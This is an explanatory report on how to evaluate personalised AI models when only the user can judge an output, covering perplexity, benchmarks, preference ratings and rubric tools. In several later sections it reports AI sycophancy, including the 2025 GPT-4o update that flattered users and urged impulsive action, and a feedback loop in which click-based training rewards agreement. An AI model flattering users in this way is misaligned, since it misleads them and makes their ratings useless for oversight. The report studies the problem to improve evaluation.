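# Evaluating personalised AI models when the user is the only judge of correctness

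## Judging a model by one person's standard

A personalised AI model is a language model adapted to one person, so the same request can get different answers depending on who makes it. Evaluating such a model means checking whether its outputs are right for that person. Sometimes anyone can check, because the answer is on record. Often, though, only the person who asked can judge whether the output is right, so an evaluator has no answer key and outside raters can't help.

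Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, describe personalisation as a change to a probability. A language model writes by picking one word at a time, and the chance of each word depends on the words before it: p(next word | words so far). In a personalised model, the chance also depends on the user: p(next word | words so far, user).

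Developers commonly personalise a model in four ways. The simplest is to place a set of instructions before every conversation. Another is stored memory, in which the system keeps notes on the user and adds them to later prompts. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have this feature. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, call such prompt-level methods the dominant kind because they need few resources and scale well. A third way is retrieved history, in which the system searches the user's past conversations or documents for passages close to the current request and adds them to the prompt. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the quality of the search limits the results. The fourth is to train the model further on the user's own feedback. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, did this by learning a short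 block of numbers for each person that goes before every prompt.

The choice of method affects cost, privacy and how easily a user can see what the system holds about them, but it does not change what counts as a good output.

### Three kinds of task

Some tasks have external ground truth, meaning an answer that can be checked without asking the user, such as a test result or a recorded fact. Personalisation can make a model less accurate on these tasks. Sun and colleagues define a "personalization-induced hallucination" as a case where the model answers a factual question correctly without the user's information and wrongly with it. They also ran a simulation in which small language models played students and larger ones played teachers. They removed every question that a student could already answer, sampled 100 of the rest, and let the student question the teacher before giving a final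 answer. Students whose teacher could draw on a user's history were 10.5% less accurate on average than students whose teacher could not. No people took part, so the size of the effect on real users is unknown. But a user's satisfaction with the answer to a factual question does not show that the answer is correct.

On other tasks, people differ in taste. PRISM-X builds on an earlier dataset, PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". If one person rates a chatty reply near the top and another rates it near the bottom, neither has made a mistake. People also differ in what they expect. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) gives the example of a recommendation system that is useful 60% of the time, which one user may call a success and another a failure.

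The harder case lies between fact and taste, where a person holds a definite standard, with rules that an output either meets or breaks, but nobody else is bound by it. Commercial translators have worked under such standards for years, and many use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for finding and grading errors in a translation. W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a working glossary for the framework, defines an error as a violation of a rule of good writing or translation "according to specifications", and the specifications come from the project. *Preliminary Stage*, a guide to setting up an MQM evaluation, concludes that no universal metric exists, because the same error may be critical in one project and minor in another. If one client wants the day written before the month and another wants the reverse, each can correctly mark as an error what the other accepts.

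Translation clients usually write down their specifications, but users of AI models mostly don't, and the products have not made it easy. *Epistemic Alignment* (2025) examined custom prompts that people had shared online and found elaborate workarounds for telling a model how to deliver knowledge. At the time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered an adequate way to specify this.

An invented analyst will serve as the running example. The analyst has a personalised model draft short memos and judges them by three rules:

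1. Every estimate needs a range.
2. Causal words are only for experiments.
3. Every source needs a date.

Suppose a draft contains the sentence "The price rise cost us 4,000 customers, according to the sales survey." Most offices would accept it. By the analyst's rules it has three faults: the 4,000 has no range, "cost us" is a causal claim with no experiment behind it, and the survey has no date. These rules are the user's standard, the criteria one person uses to judge an output right or wrong, whether or not they are written down.

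The same sentence can raise the other two kinds of question. If the survey actually recorded 3,000 lost customers, the sentence's figure is wrong whatever the analyst thinks of it. If the analyst merely finds the sentence flat, the objection is a matter of taste.

### Preferences and errors

A preference ("I like this better") ranks outputs against each other, while an error report ("This is wrong by my rules, and here is why") checks one output against a rule. The difference is clearest when a user compares two drafts, because only an error report can show that both failed. If two memos both have undated sources, for example, the analyst can pick the better one, but it will still be faulty.

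The analyst's reason matters as much as the verdict. A colleague who thinks the rule about causal words is absurdly strict can still find where a memo breaks it if the analyst has given the reason, but not if the analyst has only given a thumbs-down.

The European Parliament's *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024) separates errors from other feedback on translations. Evaluators grade each error as minor, major or critical, with multipliers of 50, 150 and 1,500. They label comments on passages they do not consider wrong "Neutral", and these comments do not affect the mark. The analyst could likewise note that a memo is too wordy without counting it as faulty.

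In practice, a user's tastes and rules can be hard to tell apart. Someone who rejects every draft over two pages may be expressing a taste or applying a rule, and may not know which. A workable test is whether they would reject the next long draft even if they liked everything else about it. If they would, the limit is probably an unwritten rule.

### Correctness that only the user can settle

Momen Ghazouani's 2026 concept paper on "User-Centric Error Modeling" focuses on this kind of error. This account follows *Reframing AI Personalization Through User-Defined Error Semantics*, a review in The Ilantic Journal, which also published the paper. The proposal includes no technical specification or demonstration, so it is best read as a clear statement of a problem.

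Ghazouani argues that current personalisation adjusts only surface features such as tone, length and formatting. A model may learn that a user likes brief answers but not that the user works in a Bayesian framework and regards frequentist reasoning as a mistake. Ghazouani proposes that users explain why an output is wrong given their goals, assumptions and way of reasoning. The system keeps these explanations as a lasting record of what the user counts as an error and uses it to guide later outputs, which the user also corrects. The user makes many corrections at first, but errors should become rare if the method works.

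The paper lists as an open problem for evaluation that the ground truth about what is correct for a user exists only in that user's judgments. This might mean that whatever the user says about an output is true. The analyst then cannot overlook an undated source, because any memo the analyst passes is good by definition. Or it might mean that the user sets the standard but can still misapply it, for example when tired or in a hurry. If the user's verdicts can't be mistaken, there is nothing to measure except the number of complaints, and a model would score perfectly if its user stopped reading the outputs.

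The more useful reading is that users can misapply their own rules, so evaluators need to distinguish real errors from reported errors. A real error is an output that fails the user's standard on careful inspection, whether or not the user noticed. A reported error is an output that the user marked, corrected or edited. Evaluators want to know about real errors but usually only have data on reported ones.

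The Ilantic Journal's reviewer raises two objections. The first is that people may not be able to put their standards into words, since some of what an expert counts as wrong becomes clear only through repeated examples. The second is that preference and error may be harder to separate in practice than the framework suggests, because someone explaining an error may really be expressing a preference for a certain style of reasoning. Both objections seem right, but they matter less for the analyst, whose three rules are explicit, than they would for a novelist judging dialogue.

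### Whose word is final

Ghazouani sets out three positions on how far the user's authority should reach, and according to the review does not choose between them.

The user's word might be final only within limited domains. *Interpretive Authority* argues that people must remain the ultimate interpreters of their own emotional states, however persuasive a system's alternative account may be. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues define the user's domain by external limits. The law sets the outer bounds on what a model may do for anyone, the provider sets narrower ones, and users are free to adapt the model within those limits.

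Authority might instead be shared between user and system. *PersonaDual* (2026) gives some idea of how that could work. Its single model has an objective mode and a personalised mode and learns to choose between them for each query, so the system helps determine whether the user's personal context applies at all. This becomes a problem when the user and the system disagree. Suppose a new pricing rule took effect in only some regions by accident, and the model treats this as close enough to an experiment to justify "led to" in the memo. The analyst disagrees. One judgement has to prevail before anyone can count the memo as faulty or sound.

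Alternatively, the user's word might be final on everything. The review mentions the obvious worry, a user whose idea of correctness includes denying established science. A less obvious problem is that models drift towards agreement when they have personal information about the user. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with and without user profiles and retrieved memories. Adding the personal material worsened their scores for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, by 61.7% on average. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and models failed by siding with someone clearly at fault. In PRISM-X, 530 people compared models without knowing which was which and preferred the fine-tuned ones, which were also more sycophantic. If the user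 is the final judge of everything, this flattery may never be counted as an error.

Limited authority is the natural choice for the analyst. The analyst should decide whether an estimate needs a range, but not whether the survey took place in March.

### Reliability and validity

Any count of errors depends on a measuring procedure, here a person reading memos, and the procedure can fail in two ways.

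A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. In *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024) report that trained linguists tend to agree about the quality of a long sample but disagree about single segments, including where an error begins and how serious it is. They attribute this to the ambiguity of language, not poor training, and cite earlier work suggesting that a quality score needs more than 200 sentences to become stable. A verdict on one sentence is therefore unreliable, and a score over a long document is a better measure. A personalised model has only one judge, so the corresponding worry is whether that judge would give the same verdict twice.

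A measure is valid if it captures what it is meant to. Suppose the analyst writes a script to check the rule about dating sources, and it passes any memo containing a four-digit year. The script is perfectly reliable, because it returns the same result every time it checks the same memo. But it is not a valid check of the rule, because it will pass a memo with "2026" in the title and no date on any source.

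### The analyst's numbers

The figures in this example are invented. In month 1 the analyst reads 200 memos and marks 60 as faulty. In month 6 the analyst reads another 200 and marks 24. A faulty memo counts once, however many rules it breaks. The rate falls by 18 points, from 30% to 12%, so the analyst could report that errors are down by 60% (18/30).

At least four explanations could account for the fall in reported errors. The model may have improved, so that its drafts break the rules less often. The memos may have become easier. If month 1 was mostly forecasts and month 6 mostly meeting summaries, there were fewer estimates to get wrong. The analyst's standard may have loosened after months of reading the model's prose (criteria drift), so that "driven by" no longer looks like a causal claim. Or the analyst may be checking less carefully and missing faults.

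Any one of these could cause the whole fall, and in a real office several would probably contribute. The later sections change one at a time and hold the others fixed. Their results are therefore alternative explanations of the same two counts, and adding them up would account for the same 36 memos several times.

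## Why perplexity, benchmark scores and preference ratings miss individual fit

The analyst found the 60 faulty memos of month 1 by reading all 200. Few developers can get that much of a user's time, so most judge a model by measures that take less of it. Perplexity needs only a text and the probabilities the model assigns to it. A benchmark needs a fixed set of questions and a way to score the answers. Preference ratings need people to pick the better of two replies or click thumbs up or down. A model can improve on any of these measures while its memos break the analyst's rules as often as before.

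### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text that already exists. The evaluator feeds in the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and records the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard formula, which in plain notation is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × sum of ln p(token | tokens before it) )

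N is the number of tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 has a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible. If it gives each one a probability of 0.5, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

Suppose a 100-token text contains one word that decides whether it is correct. In a memo for the analyst, that might be "preceded" in "the price rise preceded the fall in sales", where "caused" would break the rule about causal words. Two models read the text:

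| | Each of 99 ordinary tokens | The deciding word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.01 | 2.08 |
| Model B | 0.45 | 0.9 | 2.21 |

For A, the average is (99 × 0.693 + 4.605) / 100 = 0.732, and exp(0.732) is 2.08. For B, it is (99 × 0.799 + 0.105) / 100 = 0.792, which gives 2.21. Lower is better, so A scores better, because its small advantage on the 99 words that don't matter outweighs its huge disadvantage on the deciding word. But if each model wrote the sentence itself, A would choose the right word about one time in 100 and B nine times in ten. A's probability for that word could fall to about 1 in 38,000 before the two perplexities were equal.

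*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a wide class of transformers, the design behind most language models, a wrong output can have nearly the same perplexity as a correct one. The proof uses the task of copying a string of 0s and 1s. If a model can copy some string correctly and confidently however long it gets, then flipping one bit in a long enough version barely changes the model's output probabilities. The model therefore writes out the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. Perplexity averages that one mistake over the whole string, so as the string grows, the perplexity of the failed copy approaches that of the correct one. If the model was certain of the original, it approaches the best possible score. The paper reports the same trend in a small model trained only to copy and, with more noise, in Google's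 Gemma 3 4B.

Averaging is only part of the trouble, because perplexity also mixes how often a model is right with how sure it is. For a model that makes yes-or-no predictions with accuracy a and constant confidence c, Veličković and colleagues' formula amounts to:

ln(perplexity) = −a ln(c) − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

Perplexity can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one because it heavily penalises mistakes made with near certainty. A model that is right 95% of the time and always gives its answer a 99.9% probability has a perplexity of 1.41, which is worse than the 1.38 of a model that is right 90% of the time and always gives its answer 90%. Too little confidence also worsens the score. A model that is right 90% of the time but gives its answers only 60% probability scores 1.74, worse than the 1.65 of a model that is right 80% of the time and gives its answers 80%.

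Veličković and colleagues tested how often this matters in practice by training a model to work out whether a string contained an odd number of 1s. The training strings had up to 16 bits, and the team saved a copy of the model every 100 steps. On new strings of lengths seen in training, copies with lower perplexity were also more accurate (a correlation of −0.94). On 128-bit strings that relationship disappeared, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. This task is very different from writing office memos, but one person's private rules are probably also unfamiliar to a model trained on everyone's writing, and perplexity was least reliable on the unfamiliar strings.

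Ordinary language models show a milder version of the problem. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023) compared perplexity on Wikipedia text with accuracy on a test of factual knowledge. The two measures mostly agreed, but GPT-J-6B had slightly better perplexity than the much larger OPT-66B (7.4 against 7.6) and lower accuracy (53.5% against 57.7%).

### Text overlap

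ROUGE, a family of scores first developed for automatic summaries, compares a model's text with a reference text that a person wrote. The simplest version, ROUGE-1 recall, is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the output. Suppose the analyst has written this reference sentence:

"Sales fell by 4% to 6% after the price rise, according to the March 2026 survey."

One draft copies the reference sentence but changes "after" to "because of". It scores 94% because it contains 15 of the 16 reference words, but it breaks the rule about causal words. Another draft reads, "The March 2026 survey shows sales down 4% to 6% following the price rise." It breaks no rule but scores only 69% because it contains 11 of the 16 words.

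Like perplexity, ROUGE counts every word equally, so the word that decides whether the sentence is acceptable counts for one sixteenth. In a 300-word memo it would count for one three-hundredth. More elaborate versions of ROUGE match pairs of words or longer sequences, but they still don't account for which words the analyst cares about.

### What perplexity and overlap are good for

Perplexity and overlap scores are repeatable, take little compute and don't need the user's time. If a developer trains a model further on the analyst's memos and its perplexity on ordinary text rises sharply, the training has probably damaged it. Overlap is useful when the exact words matter, for example to check that every memo includes a standard disclaimer.

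Perplexity depends heavily on the choice of test text. *Language Models* (2023), an introduction for non-specialists, explains that perplexity falls as the test text becomes more like the training text, and can approach 1 if the model has memorised the test text. So a developer who trains and tests a model on the same old memos of the analyst's will get an excellent score whether or not the model predicts the next memo well.

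Perplexity is more informative when the two texts differ only in the part that matters. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* used it this way on BrainBench, a test that pairs original neuroscience abstracts with altered versions. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice. The analyst could build similar pairs of sentences, identical except that one uses "preceded" and the other "caused", and count how often the model gives the acceptable version lower perplexity. This would show whether the model favours wording that follows the rule when everything else is equal, but not how often a whole memo breaks the rule.

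### Benchmark scores

A benchmark needs an answer key, so it works best where external ground truth exists. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, for example, averages tests of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. A model's score on it may predict whether the figures in a memo add up, but the index doesn't test whether the memo dates its sources. TellOnce, covered in the section on counting errors, shows that task scores can stay flat while violation rates differ greatly.

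In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) measured the gap between benchmark rankings and individual preferences. Their data came from Arena, a website where a user types a prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models and votes for one, a tie or "both bad". They used 128,317 votes on English prompts from 2024 and 2025, covering 105 models. They recorded 13 features of every reply, such as length, tables, emoji and links, and had a language model score its factual accuracy from 0 to 10.

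They then fitted a choice model, a statistical description of how people vote. It gives each reply a value for each user:

value = worth of its style + worth of the model that wrote it − cost of its inaccuracy + chance

The weights differ from user to user. The probability that a user picks reply A over reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B)), where the values exclude random variation in the user's choice. This probability is 50% when the values are equal and 73% when A's value is one point higher.

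The study used the fitted model to simulate 1,000 users and compared ways of choosing which of ten models should answer each of 4,916 prompts. The baseline always used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten for the average user. One system chose the reply that would best suit the average user on each prompt. Another also took the individual user's tastes into account.

| What the system uses to choose a reply | Predicted win rate against the baseline | Average benchmark index of the chosen models |
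|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always Gemini 2.5 Pro) | baseline | 70 |
| The prompt | 54% | 68 |
| The prompt and the user's tastes | 65% | 63 |

The system that had information about the user won most often, while choosing models with lower benchmark scores. Even if each simulated user had to stay with one model, 53% would be better off with a model other than the one that suits the average user.

These win rates are predictions, because nobody voted on the replies that the systems chose. The same choice model picked each reply and then scored it, so any mistake in the choice model counts as a gain. Links could cause such a mistake, because the choice model scores a reply higher for including a link, whether or not the link works. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predicted win rate rose to 68% when it received written instructions about each simulated user's tastes, and links accounted for 42% of the gain over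 a fresh reply without instructions.

Part of the 65% comes from having ten replies to choose from, which helps even if one model wrote them all. When Fradkin and colleagues let the system that knew the user choose among ten replies from Gemini alone, it still won 61% of the time. In their simulation, using ten different models adds some benefit, but much less than the headline comparison suggests.

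That variation between replies causes trouble for any evaluator. The authors had nine of the models answer 497 prompts five times each. For the average user, the value of one model's replies to the same prompt had a standard deviation of 0.56. The persistent differences in how well models suited particular prompts had a standard deviation of 0.54. Reliability is the share of the total variance that comes from persistent differences:

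0.54² / (0.54² + 0.56²) = 0.48

A single reply reflects chance slightly more than it reflects how well the model suits the prompt. Averaging four replies would raise the reliability to about 0.79. One draft from each of two models is not enough for the analyst to compare them on the same memo.

Chance also limits what a benchmark average can predict about a particular reply. In the Arena data, models with higher benchmark scores tended to give more accurate replies, but differences between models explained only 9% of the variation in accuracy. The rest was variation among replies by the same model. If the analyst's provider had switched to a model with a higher benchmark score in month 4, the score alone would be weak evidence that the switch caused the fall from 60 faulty memos to 24.

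All the models in this study are now old, as the paper acknowledges, and better ones may differ less in ways that users notice. The method also measures users' tastes rather than performance against a standard. An analyst can still conclude from the study that a single ranking hides large differences between users, even for something as simple as formatting.

### Vibe-testing

Many people already distrust benchmark rankings and test models informally themselves, which users call "vibe-testing". In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, most of them technical, about this habit. Respondents typically tried tasks from their own work and compared replies side by side. Most (86%) had used a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When testing, 92% looked for correctness, 59% for clarity and 41% for fit with their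 way of working.

The researchers then tried to automate the process. They wrote four personas, from a beginner learning to program to an advanced developer, and took 100 problems from each of two coding benchmarks. A language model rewrote each problem as that persona might have asked it. Other language models compared pairs of answers from the persona's point of view, although an answer that passed the benchmark's tests always beat one that failed. As a control, the researchers reworded the problems without adding anything about the persona.

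These are the shares of problems from one benchmark, MBPP+, on which GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model:

| Persona | Original prompt | Neutral rewording | Persona's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| Researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced | 91% | 93% | 58% |

The judges took the beginner's point of view in every column of the top row. Only the wording of the problem changed, and this reversed the result. Itzhak and colleagues suggest this happened because GPT-5.1 explained more when the prompt made clear that a beginner was asking. Given a bare benchmark question, it tended to answer with a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long explanations, as a tutor would.

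The results on this benchmark cover 16 comparisons, with four pairs of models for each persona. In five comparisons, a statistically significant preference for one model became a significant preference for the other. The effect was weak for two Qwen models of different sizes, and the beginner persona's preference between them didn't change.

The weak point is the judging. Six graduate students checked a small sample and agreed with the language-model judges 89% of the time on the original prompts. On the persona's prompts, where the answers were longer, agreement was lower and the result was inconclusive. The large reversals came from these prompts, where nobody has shown the judges to be right. These prompts were also longer than the originals and asked for different things, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered.

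Despite these doubts, a fair test of the analyst's model should use the analyst's real requests, in the analyst's own words. The model may write a different style of memo for a tidy request such as "Write a 200-word memo on the attached data" than for the hurried requests the analyst usually types.

### Preference ratings

The obvious remedy for benchmarks that leave out the user is to ask the user. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 people. They selected everyone who had voted at least 25 times in a public dataset of votes by 13,383 users of Chatbot Arena (now called Arena). These people had made 59 different requests on average, and the data covered 20 models.

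The study ranked the models using Elo and Bradley-Terry. Elo, which comes from chess, starts every model on the same rating and moves points from loser to winner after each vote, with more points for a surprising win. Bradley-Terry is fitted to all of a user's votes together. It gives each model a strength s, sets the probability that A beats B to s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)), and finds the strengths that make the observed votes most likely.

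Gârbacea and colleagues then compared each user's ranking with the overall one, counting only models that the user had voted on. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry, under which 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. The researchers conclude that an overall ranking is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

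The small number of votes per model is a simpler explanation for much of this. Each vote involves two models, so 59 votes give 118 appearances, or about six for each of the 20 models. A user with the minimum of 25 votes saw each model two or three times. Suppose a user would choose one model in 60% of its votes and another in 50%. After six votes on each, the less preferred model will have won more often about 26% of the time, and the two will be tied about 21% of the time. Almost half of such pairs will therefore be tied or in the wrong order, even though the user's preference never changed.

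A rough calculation shows what this does to a whole ranking. Imagine that all 115 users have identical tastes. The share of six votes that a model wins has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. If the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected correlation between one user's results and the true win rates is:

10 / √(10² + 20²) = 0.45

With a standard deviation of 15 points, it would be 0.60. The spread is an assumption, and an Elo rating is not quite a win rate, but people who agreed about everything could plausibly have produced a figure close to the reported 0.43.

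The Bradley-Terry correlation of 0.04 is harder to interpret, because the other method reached 0.43 using the same votes. Bradley-Terry may therefore have lost most of the information in those votes. One possible cause is that it can't assign a finite strength to a model that won or lost all its votes, which will happen often when a user has seen a model only two or three times.

The paper interprets the gap the opposite way, suggesting that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual tastes, while Elo smooths them towards the crowd's ranking. That seems unlikely, because a user's Elo ratings start equal and change only with that user's votes. Smoothing would therefore pull the models towards a tie, not towards anyone else's ranking. The paper's confidence intervals don't settle the question, because they measure the precision of the average over users, not the reliability of each user's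 ranking.

Gârbacea and colleagues offer some evidence that the differences between users are real. They predicted each person's ratings from the topics and writing style of that person's requests, and reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry, compared with guessing the average for everyone. However, they tested this on only 18 users and chose the prediction model's design based on its results for the same 18.

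Two checks would separate a user's taste from noise. An evaluator could split one user's votes into random halves and rank the models from each half. If the two rankings disagree, their disagreement with the crowd's ranking means little. The evaluator could also shuffle the votes among users and repeat the analysis. If the shuffled users differ as much as the real ones, the original result was noise.

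People surely differ in which models they like, and the Arena votes that Fradkin and colleagues analysed are consistent with that. But a few dozen votes are too few to rank 20 models for one person. An analyst would need about 200 votes on each model for a ten-point gap in win rates to be twice its standard error.

### What goes into a vote

More votes would fix the noise, but it would still be unclear what each vote means, because many things influence it. In Fradkin and colleagues' choice model, if two replies are otherwise equal, a user with average tastes picks one with a perfect accuracy score over one that scores 7 out of 10 only 57% of the time, and picks one that is a standard deviation longer 60% of the time. Extra length can therefore make up for a moderate loss of accuracy.

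Some users seem to ignore accuracy altogether. An estimated 16% gave it no weight, but that estimate assumes that nobody prefers a less accurate answer. Without that assumption, a model in which 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers fits the data about equally well. Some of those users may have been unable to tell which answer was right, and some of the accuracy scores may be wrong.

Users also disagree about style. The average user slightly favours a reply with a table, but 42% of users prefer the same reply without one. If the analyst is among that 42%, they could rate a memo with three undated sources in a paragraph above one with three dated sources in a table.

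The vote records only which draft the analyst preferred overall. The reason could be that it broke fewer rules, was shorter, or reached the conclusion the analyst was hoping for. Fradkin and colleagues could separate accuracy from length only by pooling 115,396 votes from many people, which gave them the spread of tastes in the population, not the tastes of any particular person. They also simulated a system that learned individual tastes. After 40 votes, it had closed 58% of the gap between knowing only the prompt and also knowing the user. But it started with the population's tastes, and its simulated users never changed their minds.

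A thumbs-up is even less specific than a vote between two drafts, because it doesn't say what the alternative was.

### When ratings reward agreement

Agreement deserves separate attention because a model can learn to agree with its users. OpenAI found this out in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after releasing it.

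OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In the last stage of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. Stored user memories also made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

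OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good. In an A/B test, where some people get the new version and others the old one, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to back them up. The company trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts and later called this "the wrong call".

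OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to help train the model and, in A/B tests, to help decide whether the training had worked. If people click thumbs-up more often when a model agrees with them, training on clicks makes the model agree more, and a test that counts clicks records the change as an improvement.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, says that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. Personalisation is one response, but it could strengthen the feedback loop that rewards sycophancy. A model trained on one analyst's clicks is optimised only for that analyst's approval, with no thumbs-down ratings from other users to counter it. This concern is consistent with the earlier finding that sycophancy scores worsen when models have personal information about the user.

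OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let such problems block a launch. According to *Egy korszak véget ér*, an October 2026 article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, OpenAI reported that sycophantic replies in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, they fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

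In May 2026 the software developer Simon Willison quoted an Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report by Губайловский from November 2026, describes a Stanford study of how language models' known weaknesses have changed over time. Almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but the tendency to agree with the user had grown stronger.

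These results may not contradict each other. OpenAI compared two of its own models, Anthropic looked at one kind of conversation, and the Stanford researchers followed the field over several years. Each also defined sycophancy differently. Models probably flatter less crudely than GPT-4o did in April 2025, but an evaluator can't assume the problem has gone away, especially on subjects where the user has strong feelings and no answer key exists.

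The analyst can test whether the model agrees with whoever is asking. In TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), the presenter Mikah Sargent tested ChatGPT for this by giving it one made-up argument from both sides. The analyst could give the model the same forecast in two separate conversations, once as the analyst's own and once as a rival's. If the model praises the forecast only when it is presented as the analyst's, that praise is not evidence that the forecast is good.

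Without such a check, ratings could make the model in the running example look better than it is. Suppose the analyst gives a thumbs-up to every memo that seems fine, and approvals rise from 140 of 200 (70%) in month 1 to 176 of 200 (88%) in month 6. If the provider trained the model on those clicks, its memos may now follow the analyst's rules more closely. Or they may open by confirming the analyst's last forecast, which may please the analyst and make them slower to notice that the survey has no date.

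## Recording the user's criteria and testing how steadily they are applied

A thumbs-up doesn't show which rules a memo followed or broke, so an evaluator needs the rules themselves. The analyst in the running example already has three. Most people start with less, perhaps some outputs they disliked and a rough idea of why.

### From marked examples to written criteria

Suppose the analyst had started that way. The evaluator would take the 60 faulty memos from month 1 and a similar number of sound ones, because a rule based only on failures may also exclude memos the analyst likes. For each failure, the analyst would point to the words at fault and explain what is wrong with them. The evaluator can also ask for the smallest change that would make the sentence acceptable. If replacing "cost us" with "came before the loss of" is enough, the analyst objected to the causal claim, not the tone.

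The evaluator then groups similar reasons and turns each group into a criterion. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, describe a system that gives each criterion at least four parts. The rule about causal words might look like this:

| Part | The analyst's rule |
|---|---|
| When it applies | The memo links two events, such as a price rise and a fall in sales |
| What it requires | No wording that implies one caused the other, unless the evidence comes from an experiment |
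| Where it stops | Quotations are exempt, and missing ranges fall under a different rule |
| Examples | "Cost us" fails and "preceded" passes |

People often leave out scope and exceptions when they state their criteria, because these seem obvious to them. For *Who's Keeping Score*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) interviewed an emergency surgeon who gives altered consciousness more weight after an alcohol overdose than after an injury. A rule that altered consciousness is serious would not include that difference.

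The evaluator wrote the rules to fit the original memos, so the final step is to test them on new ones. A colleague applies the rules to perhaps 30 new memos while the analyst marks the same memos separately. Where the colleague and the analyst disagree, a rule may be missing or too broad, or one of them may have made a mistake. The evaluator then revises the rules and tests them on another batch.

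### Three ways to find criteria

Three systems from 2026 automate parts of this work. With iRULER, users write their criteria in advance. Feedback-to-Rubrics extracts criteria from a reviewer's comments, and Attune, the system in *Who's Keeping Score*, proposes criteria while the user scores.

In *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026), the user drafts a rubric, a table of criteria with a description of each level of quality. A language model grades the draft using a "rubric-of-rubrics", checking whether the criteria suit the task, the levels are distinct and the wording is descriptive. The user can ask why the draft received its grade and see an improved version. In a study, 36 people wrote rubrics for advertisements and public speaking. Rubrics written with iRULER averaged 86.3 out of 100, compared with 79.7 when people saw grades without explanations and 78.4 when they received only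 an overall score and general comments.

The iRULER group had guidance from the same rubric-of-rubrics used to produce these scores, which could have favoured that group. But a separate score that didn't use it showed a similar gap (83.1 against 77.4 and 76.8). The bigger problem is that a language model gave both scores, and neither measures whether a rubric captures what its writer wants. The analyst could write a clear, well-organised rubric and forget to mention dates.

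Using a rubric can expose such gaps. Bai and colleagues had six more people write rubrics and apply them straight away. These participants went back to revise their rubrics about twice on average. One noticed that a criterion meant to measure organisation was also measuring grammar. Another found it overwhelming to judge the rubric and the essay at the same time.

In Feedback-to-Rubrics, a language model drafts a rubric from a reviewer's existing comments and uses it to predict what the reviewer said about particular passages. Another model scores each prediction from 0 to 10 against the real comment, and the system revises the rubric where predictions failed. After ten rounds of revision, Yoshida and colleagues tested the best rubric on held-out documents. Across nine tasks, the average score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft and 4.93 after revision.

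Most of that gain came from six tasks in which a language model had generated the comments from an existing rubric. The average on those tasks rose from 1.4 to 4.2, but the comments followed a tidy set of rules that the system could recover. The case closest to the analyst's used a single reviewer's real comments on research proposals. The score there rose only from 3.00 to 3.42, which is less than the standard deviation of repeated runs without a rubric (0.57). The system also received the exact passages that the reviewer had commented on, so the test doesn't show whether the system can use its rubrics to find faults in an unmarked document.

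Attune scores a set of records, such as descriptions of injured patients, without a rubric or old comments. A language model compares the records in pairs and gives reasons for each choice. Attune turns recurring reasons into criteria and finds the set of scores that contradicts the fewest comparisons. The user can then correct a score, edit a criterion or describe a change in a chat, and Attune scores everything again.

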